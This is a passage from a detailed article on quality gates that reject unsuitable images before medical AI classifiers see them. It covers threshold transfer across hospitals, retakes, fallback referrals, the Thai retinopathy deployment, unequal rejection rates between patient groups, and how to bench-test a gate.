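| Hospital A, Siemens scanner | 37 of 72 | 51.4% |
| Hospital B, Philips scanner | 31 of 64 | 48.4% |
| Hospital C, GE scanner | 23 of 50 | 46.0% |
| Three hospitals together | 91 of 186 | 48.9% |

The gate caught 75% of failures at the three hospitals combined, compared with 74% on the developer's images, and wrongly rejected 16% of sound images, compared with 18%. Ma and colleagues describe this as a degradation at the new sites, but the rates are almost the same. The small sample is a stronger reason for caution. With 50 images, the 95% confidence interval for coverage at hospital C runs from about 33% to 60%. Ma and colleagues report the two error rates only for the hospitals combined, so the gate could be performing badly at one of them. Hospital C is also affiliated with the developers' own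 hospital.

"Failure" in the error rates probably covers more than the unusable images in the risk–coverage curve. If 21% of the developer's images were failures, a gate with those error rates would have rejected about 30% of all images, yet it rejected 50%. Ma and colleagues state that they did not analyze net clinical benefit, so their results show that the threshold behaved similarly at the new hospitals, but not whether rejecting half of the images is a good choice anywhere.

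Other thresholds have transferred much less well to new datasets. Akhtar and Tanveer set their gate to defer about 5% of images like those used for calibration. With BiomedCLIP, it deferred 20.3% of cases in the first new dataset and 83.2% in the second. With another model, OpenAI CLIP, it deferred 7.2% and 0.9%. The second dataset consists of ordinary clinical photographs, whereas the calibration images came from dermoscopes, the magnifying instruments that dermatologists hold against the skin.

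A hospital can detect this kind of failure without known diagnoses by running the gate on its own recent images and comparing the rejection rate with the developer's. A matching rate is only weak reassurance, because the scores may have kept the same distribution but no longer predict the classifier's errors. The hospital needs images with known diagnoses to check whether they still do.

Two hospitals with identical scanners and patients may need different thresholds, because f depends on local services. In the worked example, a hospital whose fallback finds 90% of rejected patients does best with the strictest gate, and one whose fallback finds 40% does best with no gate. Sensitivity on accepted images would be 92.0% at the first hospital and 88.7% at the second, so the developer's published figure could be right for at most one of them.

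## What happens to rejected patients, and who they are

The best threshold depends on how many cases of disease the fallback finds among rejected patients, and that depends on what staff do after a rejection. They can take another image, ask a person to read the existing one, or send the patient to another clinic. The right choice depends on why the gate rejected the image and who the patients are. A gate that mostly rejects images of people with cataracts needs a different fallback from one that mostly catches operators' mistakes.

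### Matching the next step to the cause

If the message is only "insufficient quality", the operator has to guess what went wrong. With a more specific message, such as "left eye, lower edge dark: lift the eyelid", the operator knows what to change on the next attempt. The examples below are illustrative.

| Cause of rejection | Sensible next step | Unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|
| The patient blinked or moved | Retake at once | Referral |
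| Small pupils | Darken the room or give drops, then retake | Retaking in the same conditions |
| Dense cataract | Refer to an eye clinic | More retakes |
| Folded tissue on a pathology slide | Prepare a new slide | Rescanning the same slide |
| CT reconstructed with an unlisted kernel | Reconstruct the raw data again | Scanning the patient again |

*Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* (Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues, 2021) proposes a network that predicts at the moment of capture whether a photograph is gradable. The network is designed for community screening with handheld cameras, where failures are common because staff can't easily dilate pupils. In teledermatology, patients often photograph their own skin with a phone, so feedback on image quality must make sense to someone without training.

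Dilating the pupils with drops mainly spares healthy people a referral. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* had two physicians read photographs from a handheld camera and counted every ungradable eye as positive. With drops, specificity rose from 70.4% to 89.2% for one physician and from 76.2% to 91.5% for the other, while sensitivity stayed at roughly 80%. Among 1,000 eyes without retinopathy, that means about 190 fewer referrals for the first physician and about 150 for the second. The drops also add time to the clinic visit and blur the patient's vision for a few hours.

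Having a person read rejected images saves patients a journey, but readers disagree about which images are gradable. *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening by ophthalmic clinical officers* describes 105 images that one grader considered ungradable. A second grader considered 46 of them gradable, and a third considered 34 gradable. The second grader saw no retinopathy in 74% of the images they accepted, and the third in 35%. The two sets of images overlapped only partly, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they show that a confident human reading of a rejected image isn't necessarily correct. Human readers also need to be able to refuse an image and refer the patient.

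Patients with a dense cataract should be referred from the start. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* explains that these cataracts block the view of the retina and that the patients need assessment, and possibly treatment, at an eye clinic. The model from Liu and colleagues that distinguishes technical blur from a cloudy eye could therefore be used to decide which patients to photograph again and which to refer.

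### Google's system in eleven Thai clinics

Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million patients with diabetes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes at check-ups and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks. Google's system could, in principle, give an answer in under ten minutes. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk and colleagues, 2018) reported an earlier validation on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. All the images were gradable, so the study didn't test rejection.

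Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 clinics. The visits took place over eight months in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, alongside a separate study of the system's accuracy (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

MIT Technology Review reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject any below a quality threshold. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and lighting varied between clinics. The only flaw in some rejected images was a blur or a dark area. Beede points out that clinicians differ in which images they consider gradable, depending on their equipment and experience, so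 the nurses often had reason to disagree with the system's decisions.

At first, patients whose photographs were rejected were automatically referred to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Some were worse off than under the old arrangement, in which a specialist would have looked at the photograph before anyone had to travel.

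Nurses were frustrated, especially when they believed that a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. Some spent time retaking pictures or editing them to get them past the gate. Editing is risky because brightening a dark area can satisfy an exposure check without restoring detail the camera failed to record. The nurses' own judgement could not simply replace the gate either, because Beede and colleagues found that skill at reading the photographs varied among nurses, and that most felt able to recognise retinopathy but not to judge its severity.

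Slow internet connections made things worse, because the system analysed the images on a remote server. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and staff had screened only ten in the first two hours. If the quality check runs on the clinic's own computer, staff can learn that an image needs retaking without waiting for an upload, even if the disease classifier stays on the server.

The researchers then changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image together with the patient's medical records and decided whether a referral was necessary. Beede says this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures. The team also considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adapting the model to imperfect images.

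A later prospective study tested the system in real time in Thailand's national screening programme. In a comment on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) report that the system found 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease, while local retina specialists found 84.8% at almost the same specificity. They add that the expected practical benefits, including better attendance after referral, remained unproven, and that patients might not be able to get specialist care even if they followed the advice.

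In that study the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images, according to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, which doesn't specify what the range is across. If it is across clinics, the system's rejection rate was almost five times as high at one clinic as at another. Large differences between sites are plausible. MDedge reported from a 2024 conference that photographs from nine primary care settings in Philadelphia were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics, where a trained photographer took the pictures.

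These are percentages of images, and the share of patients affected is usually higher. If each patient has one photograph per eye and the gate rejects 20% of photographs, the share of patients with at least one rejected photograph ranges from 20%, if both eyes always fail together, to 40%, if they never do.

### Rescanning slides in a pathology laboratory

In pathology, the lab can rescan a rejected slide without the patient because it still has the tissue. ReachMD's *AI Quality Control Deployment Reshapes Whole-Slide Workflow* (2026), based on a study in the Journal of Pathology Informatics, describes a gate at a large cancer centre. AIRAQc, a commercial program, checks each scanned slide for missing tissue, folds, air bubbles, blur, knife lines and pen marks. The image stays in a staging area until the program accepts it or sends it for rescanning or reprocessing, and only then goes on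 to the clinical systems.

The laboratory first ran the program on 4,250 consecutive slides from 690 cases without letting it affect routine work. The program flagged quality problems in 9% of cases, or about 62. Human reviewers confirmed 91% of those, so roughly five or six were false alarms. The program also found significant defects, mainly blur and missing tissue, on 8% of slides that the technicians' usual partial checks would have missed.

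Those percentages are hard to reconcile. Eight percent of the slides is about 340, but 62 average cases would contain only about 380 slides in total. Either the defects were heavily concentrated in a few cases or the two figures are based on different definitions of a defect, so neither is a reliable estimate of how many slides a laboratory would have to rescan.

In routine use, the program took an average of 17 seconds per image and handled more than 6,000 slides a day. Staff started with 103,094 images from one month and kept 94,995 for analysis, but the excluded images weren't necessarily rejected ones. The study didn't measure diagnostic accuracy or patient outcomes. It does show that a gate can hold back images at this volume without disrupting the laboratory, in a setting where a retake means little more than a delay for the patient.

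### How often another try works

The trial of IDx-DR, the retinal system described earlier, gives a detailed count of retakes. Innolitics reproduces the figures in its copy of the FDA's summary. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Attempt | Participants who finished at this attempt | Share of those still waiting who finished |
|---|---|---|
| First | 64.7% | 65% |
| First retry | 8.5% | 24% |
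| Second retry | 3.2% | 12% |
| Third retry | 19.7% | 83% |
| Fourth retry | 3.4% | 87% |
| Fifth retry | 0.5% | 100% |

The jump at the third retry probably comes from dilation. In the trial, 23.6% of participants needed drops, the same share that needed three or more retries (19.7% + 3.4% + 0.5%). Operators seem to have made up to three attempts with undilated pupils and then given drops. If so, repeating the photograph under the same conditions worked less and less often, but dilating the pupils worked for most of the remaining participants.

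The percentages add up to 100%, so they may leave out participants who never got a result. Including about 38 such people would lower the success rate at the third retry to about 70%, still far above the 12% at the second retry.

Given this pattern, a clinic could offer drops after one failed retry instead of two. In the trial, about 3% more of the participants would have received drops, even though a second retry would have worked for them, and the other 23.6% would have avoided a second retry that failed.

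### How retakes weaken the gate

Every retake also gives an unsuitable image another chance to pass. Suppose that a patient has a cataract so dense that no photograph of the eye is suitable, and that the gate wrongly accepts 5% of such photographs. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k photographs passes is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If a gate wrongly accepts 5% of unsuitable images and each try is independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of four unsuitable images is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. For six tries, the largest number in the IDx-DR trial, it is 26.5%. A developer who tests the gate on single images would report a false-acceptance rate of 5%, but almost one in five patients with four unsuitable photographs would get a disease result based on one of them.

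Photographs that pass on later attempts are also the least trustworthy. In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 patients can give a suitable photograph, and each of their attempts succeeds 90% of the time. The other 50 can't, but each of their photographs has a 5% chance of passing the gate.

| Try | Accepted from the 950 | Accepted from the 50 | Unsuitable among those accepted at this try |
|---|---|---|---|
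| 1 | 855 | 2.5 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 85.5 | 2.4 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 71% |

The gate is equally strict on every try, but almost everyone who can give a suitable photograph has already done so by the fourth. An image that passes on the fourth try is therefore more likely to be an unsuitable one accepted by mistake than a suitable one. In this example, a clinic should stop after two or three tries.

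Repeated attempts to photograph the same patient aren't independent. In a separate study of IDx-DR's consistency, operators photographed each of 24 people ten times. The system rejected 5 of the 240 sets of photographs for insufficient quality, and all five came from the same person. If the failures had been distributed at random, the probability of all five coming from one person would have been about one in a million.

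Correlation of this kind lowers the 18.5%. In the extreme case, the gate gives the same answer to every photograph of the same eye, so it lets through 5% of unsuitable patients whether they get one try or four. Rescanning a slide with a fold in the tissue comes close to this. In a less extreme case, one in ten of the unsuitable patients passes half the time and the rest never pass. The rate is still 5% for a single try, but for four it is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or 9.4%. As long as the average chance of passing stays at 5% from one attempt to the next, differences between patients can only lower the four-try rate.

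That condition fails when operators learn what gets past the gate. If editing and reframing raise the chance of a wrongful pass from 5% on the first try to 10%, 15% and 20% on the next three, the chance of at least one wrongful pass in four tries is 41.9%. The workarounds in Thailand suggest this could happen in practice, although nobody there measured how many edited pictures passed. A gate should therefore accept only images that come straight from the camera.

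The simplest protection is to cap the number of tries. A developer who wants to allow four can instead make the gate stricter. If attempts are independent, keeping the chance of accepting any of four unsuitable images at 5% means the gate can wrongly accept only 1.3% of unsuitable images on each try, but it will then reject more good images as well. Requiring a change before each retake, such as eye drops or a darker room, also helps because it makes a suitable image more likely. For CT and X-ray, radiation is a further reason to keep the cap low.

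The best way to choose the cap on retakes is to test the whole retake process. The developer can have operators photograph the same patients repeatedly, following the clinic's retake rules, and count how many patients end up with an unsuitable image that the gate accepted. This method doesn't assume that the gate's errors on repeated photos of the same patient are independent.

### Older patients and cloudy eyes

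*Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (Looker, Nyangoma and colleagues, 2012) covers 47,090 people who had their first eye screening after a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. For 3,567 of them (7.6%), the photographs were ungradable and the national database held no result from the fallback examination with a slit lamp, the microscope that eye specialists use. People graded these photographs, so the study shows whose images tend to be poor, not how an automated gate behaves.

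The 3,567 people with ungradable photographs had a mean age of 72, compared with 61 for everyone screened. This is expected, because pupils get smaller and cataracts become more common with age. This group had slightly better blood sugar control than the people with gradable photographs.

At their next screening, 2,198 (61.6%) of the people with ungradable photographs had no retinopathy, 356 (10.0%) had some, and 1,013 (28.4%) again had ungradable photographs. Among the 2,554 who now had a result, 13.9% had retinopathy, compared with 19.3% of people whose first photographs had been gradable.

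The main uncertainty is how many of the 1,013 had retinopathy. If none did, the rate among the 3,567 would be 10.0%, and if all did, it would be 38.4%. In the whole screened population, the same worst case raises the rate only from 19.3% to 20.8%. Looker and colleagues give 19.9%, but they counted only the more serious disease found at the next screening. A programme that looks only at its overall figures could conclude that ungradable images hardly matter, even though it knows almost nothing about more than a quarter of the people who have them.

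Other evidence also does not show that rejected patients have much more sight-threatening retinopathy. In the IDx-DR trial, 10 of the 38 participants with insufficient image quality (26%) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 24% of those with a result, but with only 38 people the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 43%. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, a study of a screening programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives, looked up the diagnoses of 799 patients with ungradable images who had an eye examination within a year. Of these patients, 2.6% had the most advanced stage of retinopathy, in which new blood vessels grow, 0.6% had the severe stage just before it, and 2.9% had swelling of the macula. Another 24.0% were diagnosed with "background" retinopathy with no severity recorded. The researchers concluded that sight-threatening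 disease was not substantially more common in this group, though milder disease might be.

That sample leaves out patients who did not turn up for an examination, and they may have been healthier or sicker than those who did. The same study found that the risk factors for ungradable images largely matched those for retinopathy itself, except for blood sugar control.

The link with other eye disease is clearer. The IDx-DR participants without a usable result differed significantly from the rest in the condition of their lenses, although that group also included people whose reference images had failed. They didn't differ significantly in age, race, ethnicity or blood sugar control, but with 73 people the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. A few patients can't be photographed because advanced retinopathy has caused bleeding that hides the retina. These patients need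 care most urgently, but they may be too rare to affect the averages.

### Pigment in the retina and the skin

A gate can also reject one group more often because it treats a normal feature as a fault. Heavily pigmented retinas, for example, look darker in photographs. If a developer sets the minimum brightness using mostly pale retinas, the gate may reject well-exposed photographs of dark ones, and retaking the photographs won't help.

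The review in Retinal Physician describes the retinal pigment score, which measures background pigmentation directly from the photograph on a continuous scale. The score correlates with self-reported ethnicity, but the groups overlap so much that ethnicity is a poor substitute for it. The review recommends the score for describing datasets and checking AI performance. An assessor could also use it to test a gate, by dividing well-taken photographs into bands of pigmentation and comparing the false-rejection rate in each. The review gives no rejection rates by pigmentation, so it doesn't show whether current gates' false-rejection rates vary with it.

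Dermatology has a similar difficulty. The same review notes that image-based algorithms are less accurate on more pigmented skin. That finding is about classifiers, but a quality gate could also perform worse on dark skin. For example, a rule might require an average brightness of at least 90 on a scale from 0 to 255. A well-exposed close-up of light skin might average 170 and one of dark skin 75, so the rule would reject the second. Checking the fraction of clipped pixels instead would avoid this mistake, because neither image has many pixels at the extremes of the scale. A learned quality model could still make the same mistake if its training set contained few good photographs of dark skin.

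The problem is harder if the classifier itself is less accurate on dark skin. Those images then lie outside its acceptance range, and the gate is right to reject them by the definitions used so far. This protects patients from wrong answers but denies one group the service. Loosening the gate would only bring the wrong answers back. Because the fault is in the classifier, the remedy is to train it on more images of dark skin and then measure its acceptance range again.

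### Equal accuracy, unequal results

Accuracy figures based only on accepted images don't show whether the gate rejects one group more often than another. In the invented example below, each of the two groups has 1,000 people with the disease, the classifier works equally well for both, and the fallback detects the disease in 40% of those the gate rejects.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the gate | 950 | 750 |
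| Flagged by the classifier | 855 | 675 |
| Accepted-image sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Found by the fallback | 20 of 50 | 100 of 250 |
| Whole-pathway sensitivity | 87.5% | 77.5% |

An audit of the classifier would show no difference between the groups, although the programme misses 225 people in group B and 125 in group A. The gap comes entirely from the rejection rates and what happens after rejection. If the fallback detected 90% of cases among rejected patients, as the classifier does among accepted ones, the programme would detect 90% of cases in both groups. Unequal rejection therefore does the most harm where the fallback is weakest. In practice, the fallback may also be weaker for the group with more rejections, for example because older patients find it harder to travel.

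The same thing can happen with the most severe cases of a disease, for example if a gate rejects most eyes with heavy bleeding. Developers should therefore report rejection rates by age, pigmentation, site and disease severity, alongside accuracy for the same groups. Rates by severity require a diagnosis from another source, such as an eye examination, because the rejected photographs can't provide one.

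### Whether referred patients attend

Much of this depends on the share of people who attend an eye clinic after an ungradable result, a figure that is hard to find. The Thai accounts describe why the journey was difficult but don't report how many people made it, and the study of 799 patients included only people who had attended.

The closest evidence comes from a randomised trial of young people with diabetes, described in the Retinal Physician review. Everyone offered AI screening at the point of care completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those given a standard referral to an eye care provider. Patients whose photographs the gate finally rejects are in much the same position as the referral group, because they have no result and must arrange an appointment. If only 22% of them completed an examination, accepting even the poor images in the previous section's worked example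 would be better than rejecting them.

The figure may not apply to other patients, because it comes from young people in the United States, where fewer than two-thirds of adults have the recommended eye screening. Older patients could be more likely to go to an eye appointment if told that a cataract may have caused the failed photograph. More patients may also attend if the screening programme books the appointment for them.

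Scotland's programme offers a slit-lamp examination when photography fails. In the study by Looker and colleagues, however, only 578 people had a slit-lamp result in the database, while another 3,567 had ungradable photographs and no slit-lamp result. Staff hadn't routinely entered these results until shortly before the study, so many of the 3,567 may have had an examination that was missing from the database. A hospital can avoid this gap by recording the reason for each final rejection, the date of the appointment, whether the patient came and what the examination found.

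## Testing the gate on its own

In a bench test, the developer runs the finished gate, with its threshold fixed, on stored images whose suitability is already known. The test measures how often the gate accepts images it should reject and rejects images it should accept. This shows whether the gate enforces the classifier's limits found in a stress test. The bench test comes before any trial on patients, where the gate's mistakes are harder to tell apart from the classifier's.

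### Choosing the test images

The test images must come from patients whose images weren't used to build the gate or set its threshold. Separating individual images isn't enough, because two photographs of one eye show the same cataract, and training the gate on one makes the other an easier test. When Nderitu and colleagues tested their gradability network for handheld retinal cameras, they kept all of a patient's photographs in the same set. However, they chose two of their three thresholds from the test results, so the error rates at those thresholds may be slightly too low.

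Some of the test images should come from hospitals that supplied none of the development data. Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues tested a program that finds folds, blur, pen marks and other artefacts on tissue slides in *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026). They used 197 regions from sources that also appeared in the development data, 64 regions from 19 sources that didn't, and 50 from separate collections. A drop in accuracy from the first group to the others would suggest that the program depends on slides coming from familiar laboratories. But they warn that two source names in the registry may belong to one institution, and they lacked the records to check which scanners were used.

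Ordinary clinic images contain too few unsuitable ones for a useful test. In the validation phase of the Indian study by Duggal and colleagues, graders called 16 of 500 eyes ungradable (3.2%). At that rate, a developer would need more than 9,000 eyes to find 300 ungradable ones, so deliberately collecting unsuitable and borderline images is more practical.

Studies often remove these difficult images instead. Nderitu and colleagues sampled only from eyes on which two earlier graders had agreed, which left out many borderline cases. *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening by ophthalmic clinical officers*, the Kenyan study of human graders, excluded patients whose eyes were too cloudy to photograph. Either set would be easier for a gate to classify than the images it would receive in a clinic.

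A test set with extra unsuitable images can't show directly how many patients the gate would accept in practice. If u is the share of unsuitable images in the clinic, coverage is

(1 − u) × (1 − false rejection rate) + u × false acceptance rate

At its middle threshold, the network from Nderitu and colleagues wrongly accepted 16.8% of ungradable images and wrongly rejected 11.0% of gradable ones. Ungradable images made up 25.3% of the test set, so coverage was 71%, and 6% of the accepted images were ungradable. In a clinic where only 5% of images are ungradable, coverage would be 85% at the same error rates, and about 1% of accepted images would be ungradable. This assumes that the clinic's ungradable images are as hard to recognise as those in the test set. If the developer has added many borderline images to the test set, the clinic's ungradable images are probably easier to recognise,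 so the developer should report error rates for borderline and obvious cases separately.

### Who decides that an image is unsuitable

The bench test needs a reference standard for quality, and studies define it differently. Duggal and colleagues called a retinal photograph gradable if at least 80% of it was visible, with a clear view as far as the third branching of the blood vessels. Nderitu and colleagues called one gradable if less than half of it was obscured or badly exposed, less than half was blurred, and the whole optic disc was in the frame. A photograph with 60% of the retina visible could be gradable by the second definition but not by the first, so the false acceptance rates in the two studies measure different things.

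Experts disagree even when they use the same definition. Two ophthalmologists graded the 3,261 handheld photographs and agreed with a kappa of 0.59. When each regraded a sample a week later, they agreed more closely with their own earlier grades, with kappas of 0.78 and 0.94. Much of the disagreement therefore came from different standards rather than carelessness.

The table gives the error rates of the network and of the second ophthalmologist, calculated from the published counts with the first ophthalmologist's labels taken as correct.

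| | False acceptance (of 825 ungradable) | False rejection (of 2,436 gradable) |
|---|---|---|
| Network, strict threshold | 66 (8.0%) | 554 (22.7%) |
| Network, middle threshold | 139 (16.8%) | 267 (11.0%) |
| Network, lenient threshold | 185 (22.4%) | 195 (8.0%) |
| Second ophthalmologist | 281 (34.1%) | 215 (8.8%) |

By this measure, a trained ophthalmologist wrongly accepted a third of the ungradable photographs. The network may have scored better only because it learned the first ophthalmologist's habits, so this result doesn't show that it judges quality better than an ophthalmologist does. The network would probably score worse if the second ophthalmologist's labels were the standard.

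The same problem appears in the Kenyan study, which used three graders. Of the 105 images that its retina specialist called ungradable, an ophthalmic nurse or clinical officer accepted 46 (43.8%) and a county ophthalmologist accepted 34. Both accepted 30 of the images, and both rejected 48. If a gate followed the majority of the three graders, a test that used only the specialist's labels would count at least 30 false acceptances.

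Graders can disagree about individual images even when their overall acceptance rates are similar. The county ophthalmologist accepted 80.5% of all images and the specialist 82.8%, but the ophthalmologist accepted 34 images that the specialist rejected and rejected about 50 that the specialist accepted.

A sound reference standard needs a written definition and at least three graders who work independently, see the images in random order and don't know what the gate decided. They should grade some images twice. The developer should keep every vote and report the gate's errors separately for unanimous and split images. An error on a unanimous image clearly comes from the gate. On split images, the developer learns more by comparing the gate's agreement with each grader to the graders' agreement with one another.

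### Labels from the classifier's failures

Graders can judge only whether people can read an image, even when they all agree. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes such subjective assessments from task-based ones, which test how well an image serves a particular purpose. For a gate, that purpose is a correct result from the classifier, so the developer could label images by whether the classifier fails on them.

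Developers of other recognition systems already do this. *Visible Iris Area as a Quality Metric for Reliable Iris Recognition* (2025) describes a gate that predicts whether an iris-matching program will classify an image correctly. Each image was used in several comparisons, and the researchers averaged the predictions to get one quality score. *Predictive Quality Assessment for Mobile Secure Graphics* (2025) labels a scan as low quality if the verification system's score for it falls below a fixed limit, and trains a small model to predict that score.

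Using a classifier's errors to label images as suitable or unsuitable is harder with a diagnosis, because the classifier can be right by luck. Suppose that 1,000 retinal photographs are completely black and that 900 of the patients are healthy. A classifier that finds no signs of disease returns 1,000 negatives, and 900 of them are correct. Labelling by errors would mark those 900 black photographs as suitable. It would also mark a perfect photograph as unsuitable if the classifier got it wrong only because the disease was borderline.

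Both mistakes become less serious when the developer labels groups of images instead of single images. Each group contains images with the same defect at the same severity, and it is unsuitable if the classifier's sensitivity or specificity on it falls below the claimed level. The black photographs would be labelled unsuitable because the classifier's sensitivity on them is zero. Each group needs images from enough patients with and without the disease, and the groups should have similar proportions of borderline cases.

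The developer can then compare the two kinds of label. The most dangerous images are those that graders accept but the classifier can't handle, like the sharp-kernel CT scans, because a test against human labels alone would count accepting them as correct.

Other images look poor to people, but the classifier still classifies them correctly. Parreño Centeno and colleagues found that strictly excluding artefacts removed about 43% of the candidate image tiles for a lung cancer task. Models trained with and without the exclusion differed little once the training sets were the same size. The experiment concerned training images, so it is only weak evidence that many visible artefacts are harmless when a classifier is in use. A developer may still want the gate to reject images that no human can read, because nobody could check the classifier's answer against them.

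### Which way each measure runs

A bench test should report the share of unsuitable images that the gate accepts (the false acceptance rate) and the share of suitable images that it rejects (the false rejection rate). Many studies report sensitivity and specificity instead, so readers have to find out whether "positive" means a suitable image or an unsuitable one.

In the study by Duggal and colleagues, positive means gradable. The 99.5% that their abstract calls the "sensitivity of image gradability" is the share of all eyes, not only the gradable ones, that the AI called gradable. The table translates the reported figures using the counts from the Punjab health centre given in the first section.

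| Reported figure | Calculation | Meaning for the gate |
|---|---|---|
| "Sensitivity" in the abstract, 99.5% | 682 of 686 eyes | Coverage |
| Sensitivity in the results, 100% | 636 of 636 gradable eyes | No false rejections |
| Specificity, 8% | 4 of 50 ungradable eyes | False acceptance rate of 92% |
| Positive predictive value, 93.2% | 636 of 682 accepted eyes | Share of accepted eyes that were gradable |

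Only the specificity shows that the gate hardly worked. The 93.2% is barely above the 92.7% that accepting every eye would give. There were only 50 ungradable eyes, but the false acceptance rate is high even at the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 81% to 98%.

A warning sign had appeared in the validation phase, when two of the three programs tested accepted all 500 eyes, including the 16 that the graders called ungradable. The researchers chose one of those two for the health centre because it was best at detecting retinopathy. The company then retrained it, but had little reason to fix the gate because the program had been chosen for its accuracy on disease.

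The names of error rates can mislead in the same way. In *Predictive Quality Assessment for Mobile Secure Graphics*, the "false non-match rate" is the share of low-quality scans that the gate wrongly accepts. In the iris study, the same term describes the matching program's failure to recognise a person. An assessor should ask for the four counts behind any rate, because they make its meaning clear.

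### Errors by device and by defect

A gate's average error rate can hide a much higher rate on one device. Suppose three cameras each supply 100 unsuitable images, and the gate wrongly accepts 15 of the 300, or 5%. If 1, 2 and 12 of those 15 came from the first, second and third cameras, the gate wrongly accepted 12% of the third camera's unsuitable images, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 20%. A hospital that owns only the third camera needs to know that camera's rate.

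A difference in acceptance rates between types of image is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure how often the gate is wrong. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, the MedGemma gate for chest X-rays passed 83.1% of genuine images taken from back to front, the standard view for patients who can stand, but only 47.5% of front-to-back images from portable machines. The paper attributes the gap to worse positioning and more equipment in the picture, and many of the rejections may have been right. But the gate was instructed not to treat portable images or medical devices as faults in themselves, and without a human reference standard nobody can tell how many rejections were wrong. If many were, the patients affected would mostly be those too ill to leave their beds.

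The developer should also report false acceptances for each type of defect. *ScienceBuddy-PV* (You, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example, although its gate checks a program's output rather than its input. The program outlines narrowed sections of the heart's arteries on X-ray images. The gate accepts an outline if its size is plausible and at least a quarter of it overlaps the predicted vessel. The researchers introduced four kinds of fault into the correct outlines for 300 test images and counted how many of the faulty outlines the gate accepted.

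| Outline given to the gate | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Mirrored left to right | 2.0% |
| Outline drawn at random from the test set | 3.0% |
| Shifted vertically | 6.0% |
| Enlarged | 11.7% |
| Correct outline, unchanged | 44.3% |

The gate's acceptance rate averaged 5.7% across the four faults, but it accepted enlarged outlines almost six times as often as mirrored ones. More importantly, it rejected 55.7% of the correct outlines (last row). Its acceptance rates for faulty outlines are therefore low partly because it rejects most outlines, correct or faulty.

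You et al. don't call these rates false acceptances because nobody checked that every altered outline was wrong. A shifted outline can still cover the narrowing, and the random draw can return the original. Developers who add defects to images face the same problem, since a lightly blurred image may still be suitable. They should count an accepted image as an error only if the defect is severe enough to take it outside the acceptance range.

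Breaking down results by defect requires someone to record the defects. Nderitu and colleagues had no counts of why images were ungradable, only the graders' impression that obscured views were the most common reason. Ticking a cause during grading is much easier than regrading thousands of images later.

### Making a defect worse in steps

Testing on real images shows whether the gate works on the defects in the test set. To see how the gate responds as a defect worsens, the developer adds one defect to suitable images in increasing amounts and records the gate's score and decision at each step. The score should never improve as the defect worsens, and the gate should start rejecting images at about the point where the classifier fails.

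The wrist-fracture classifier met the invented 85% requirement used earlier at a blur width of 0.5 but not at 1.0. A suitable gate would therefore accept most images at 0.5 and reject most at 1.0. If it rejected nothing until the blur reached 3.0, its threshold would be far too lenient, even if its score fell correctly at every step.

The MedGemma gate often failed even to rate a clean image above a damaged copy of it. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, the researchers took 300 chest X-rays, two-thirds of them computer-generated, and made six damaged copies of each, using blur, shrinking and noise at two strengths each. Among the 1,800 pairs, the clean image got the higher rating in 650 and the damaged copy in 426. The remaining 724 pairs were ties or lacked a usable answer. When the ratings differed, the damaged copy got the higher one 40% of the time. Ties may be acceptable if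 the damage was too slight to matter, but the reversals show that the rating did not reliably detect these defects.

Another set of instructions produced fewer reversals (228) but also fewer correct orderings (582). A developer who compared only the correct orderings would have missed the increase in reversals.

The developer should repeat the test with pairs of defects, because one defect can mask another, as noise masked blur in the earlier sharpness score example. Testing each defect alone wouldn't reveal this.

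### Repeating the test on the same person

The gate should return the same result if the developer submits the same file twice. It is harder to establish whether the result stays the same when someone takes a new picture of the same patient. That test needs several operators and cameras, and many patients whose images are close to the threshold, where a slight change is most likely to reverse the result.

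In the IDx-DR repeatability study mentioned earlier, the system rejected 5 of 240 sets of photographs, all from one of the 24 participants. According to the FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics, half of the participants had more than mild retinopathy. Three operators photographed the participants with two cameras of the same model, leaving at least 15 minutes between sessions.

The study reports 99.6% agreement between repeated results, but the researchers excluded the five rejected sets before calculating it. The figure therefore describes only the disease classifier, which gave a different answer for one of the 235 remaining sets. The gate passed 23 people every time and one person in five of ten sessions.

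The study included only one borderline patient, so it provides little evidence of how the gate treats such patients. It also can't show whether the five rejections were right, because nobody independently judged the quality of the photographs. In a better test, researchers would recruit perhaps 50 people with small pupils or early cataracts, have independent graders judge every photograph, and report how many people got mixed decisions. Mixed decisions could be correct if the graders found that a person's photographs varied in quality.

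### Wrong images, broken files and a gate that doesn't answer

The test set also needs files that should never reach the classifier:

- the wrong organ, such as a hand X-ray sent to a chest classifier
- the wrong view, such as a side view of the chest or a photograph of the front of the eye
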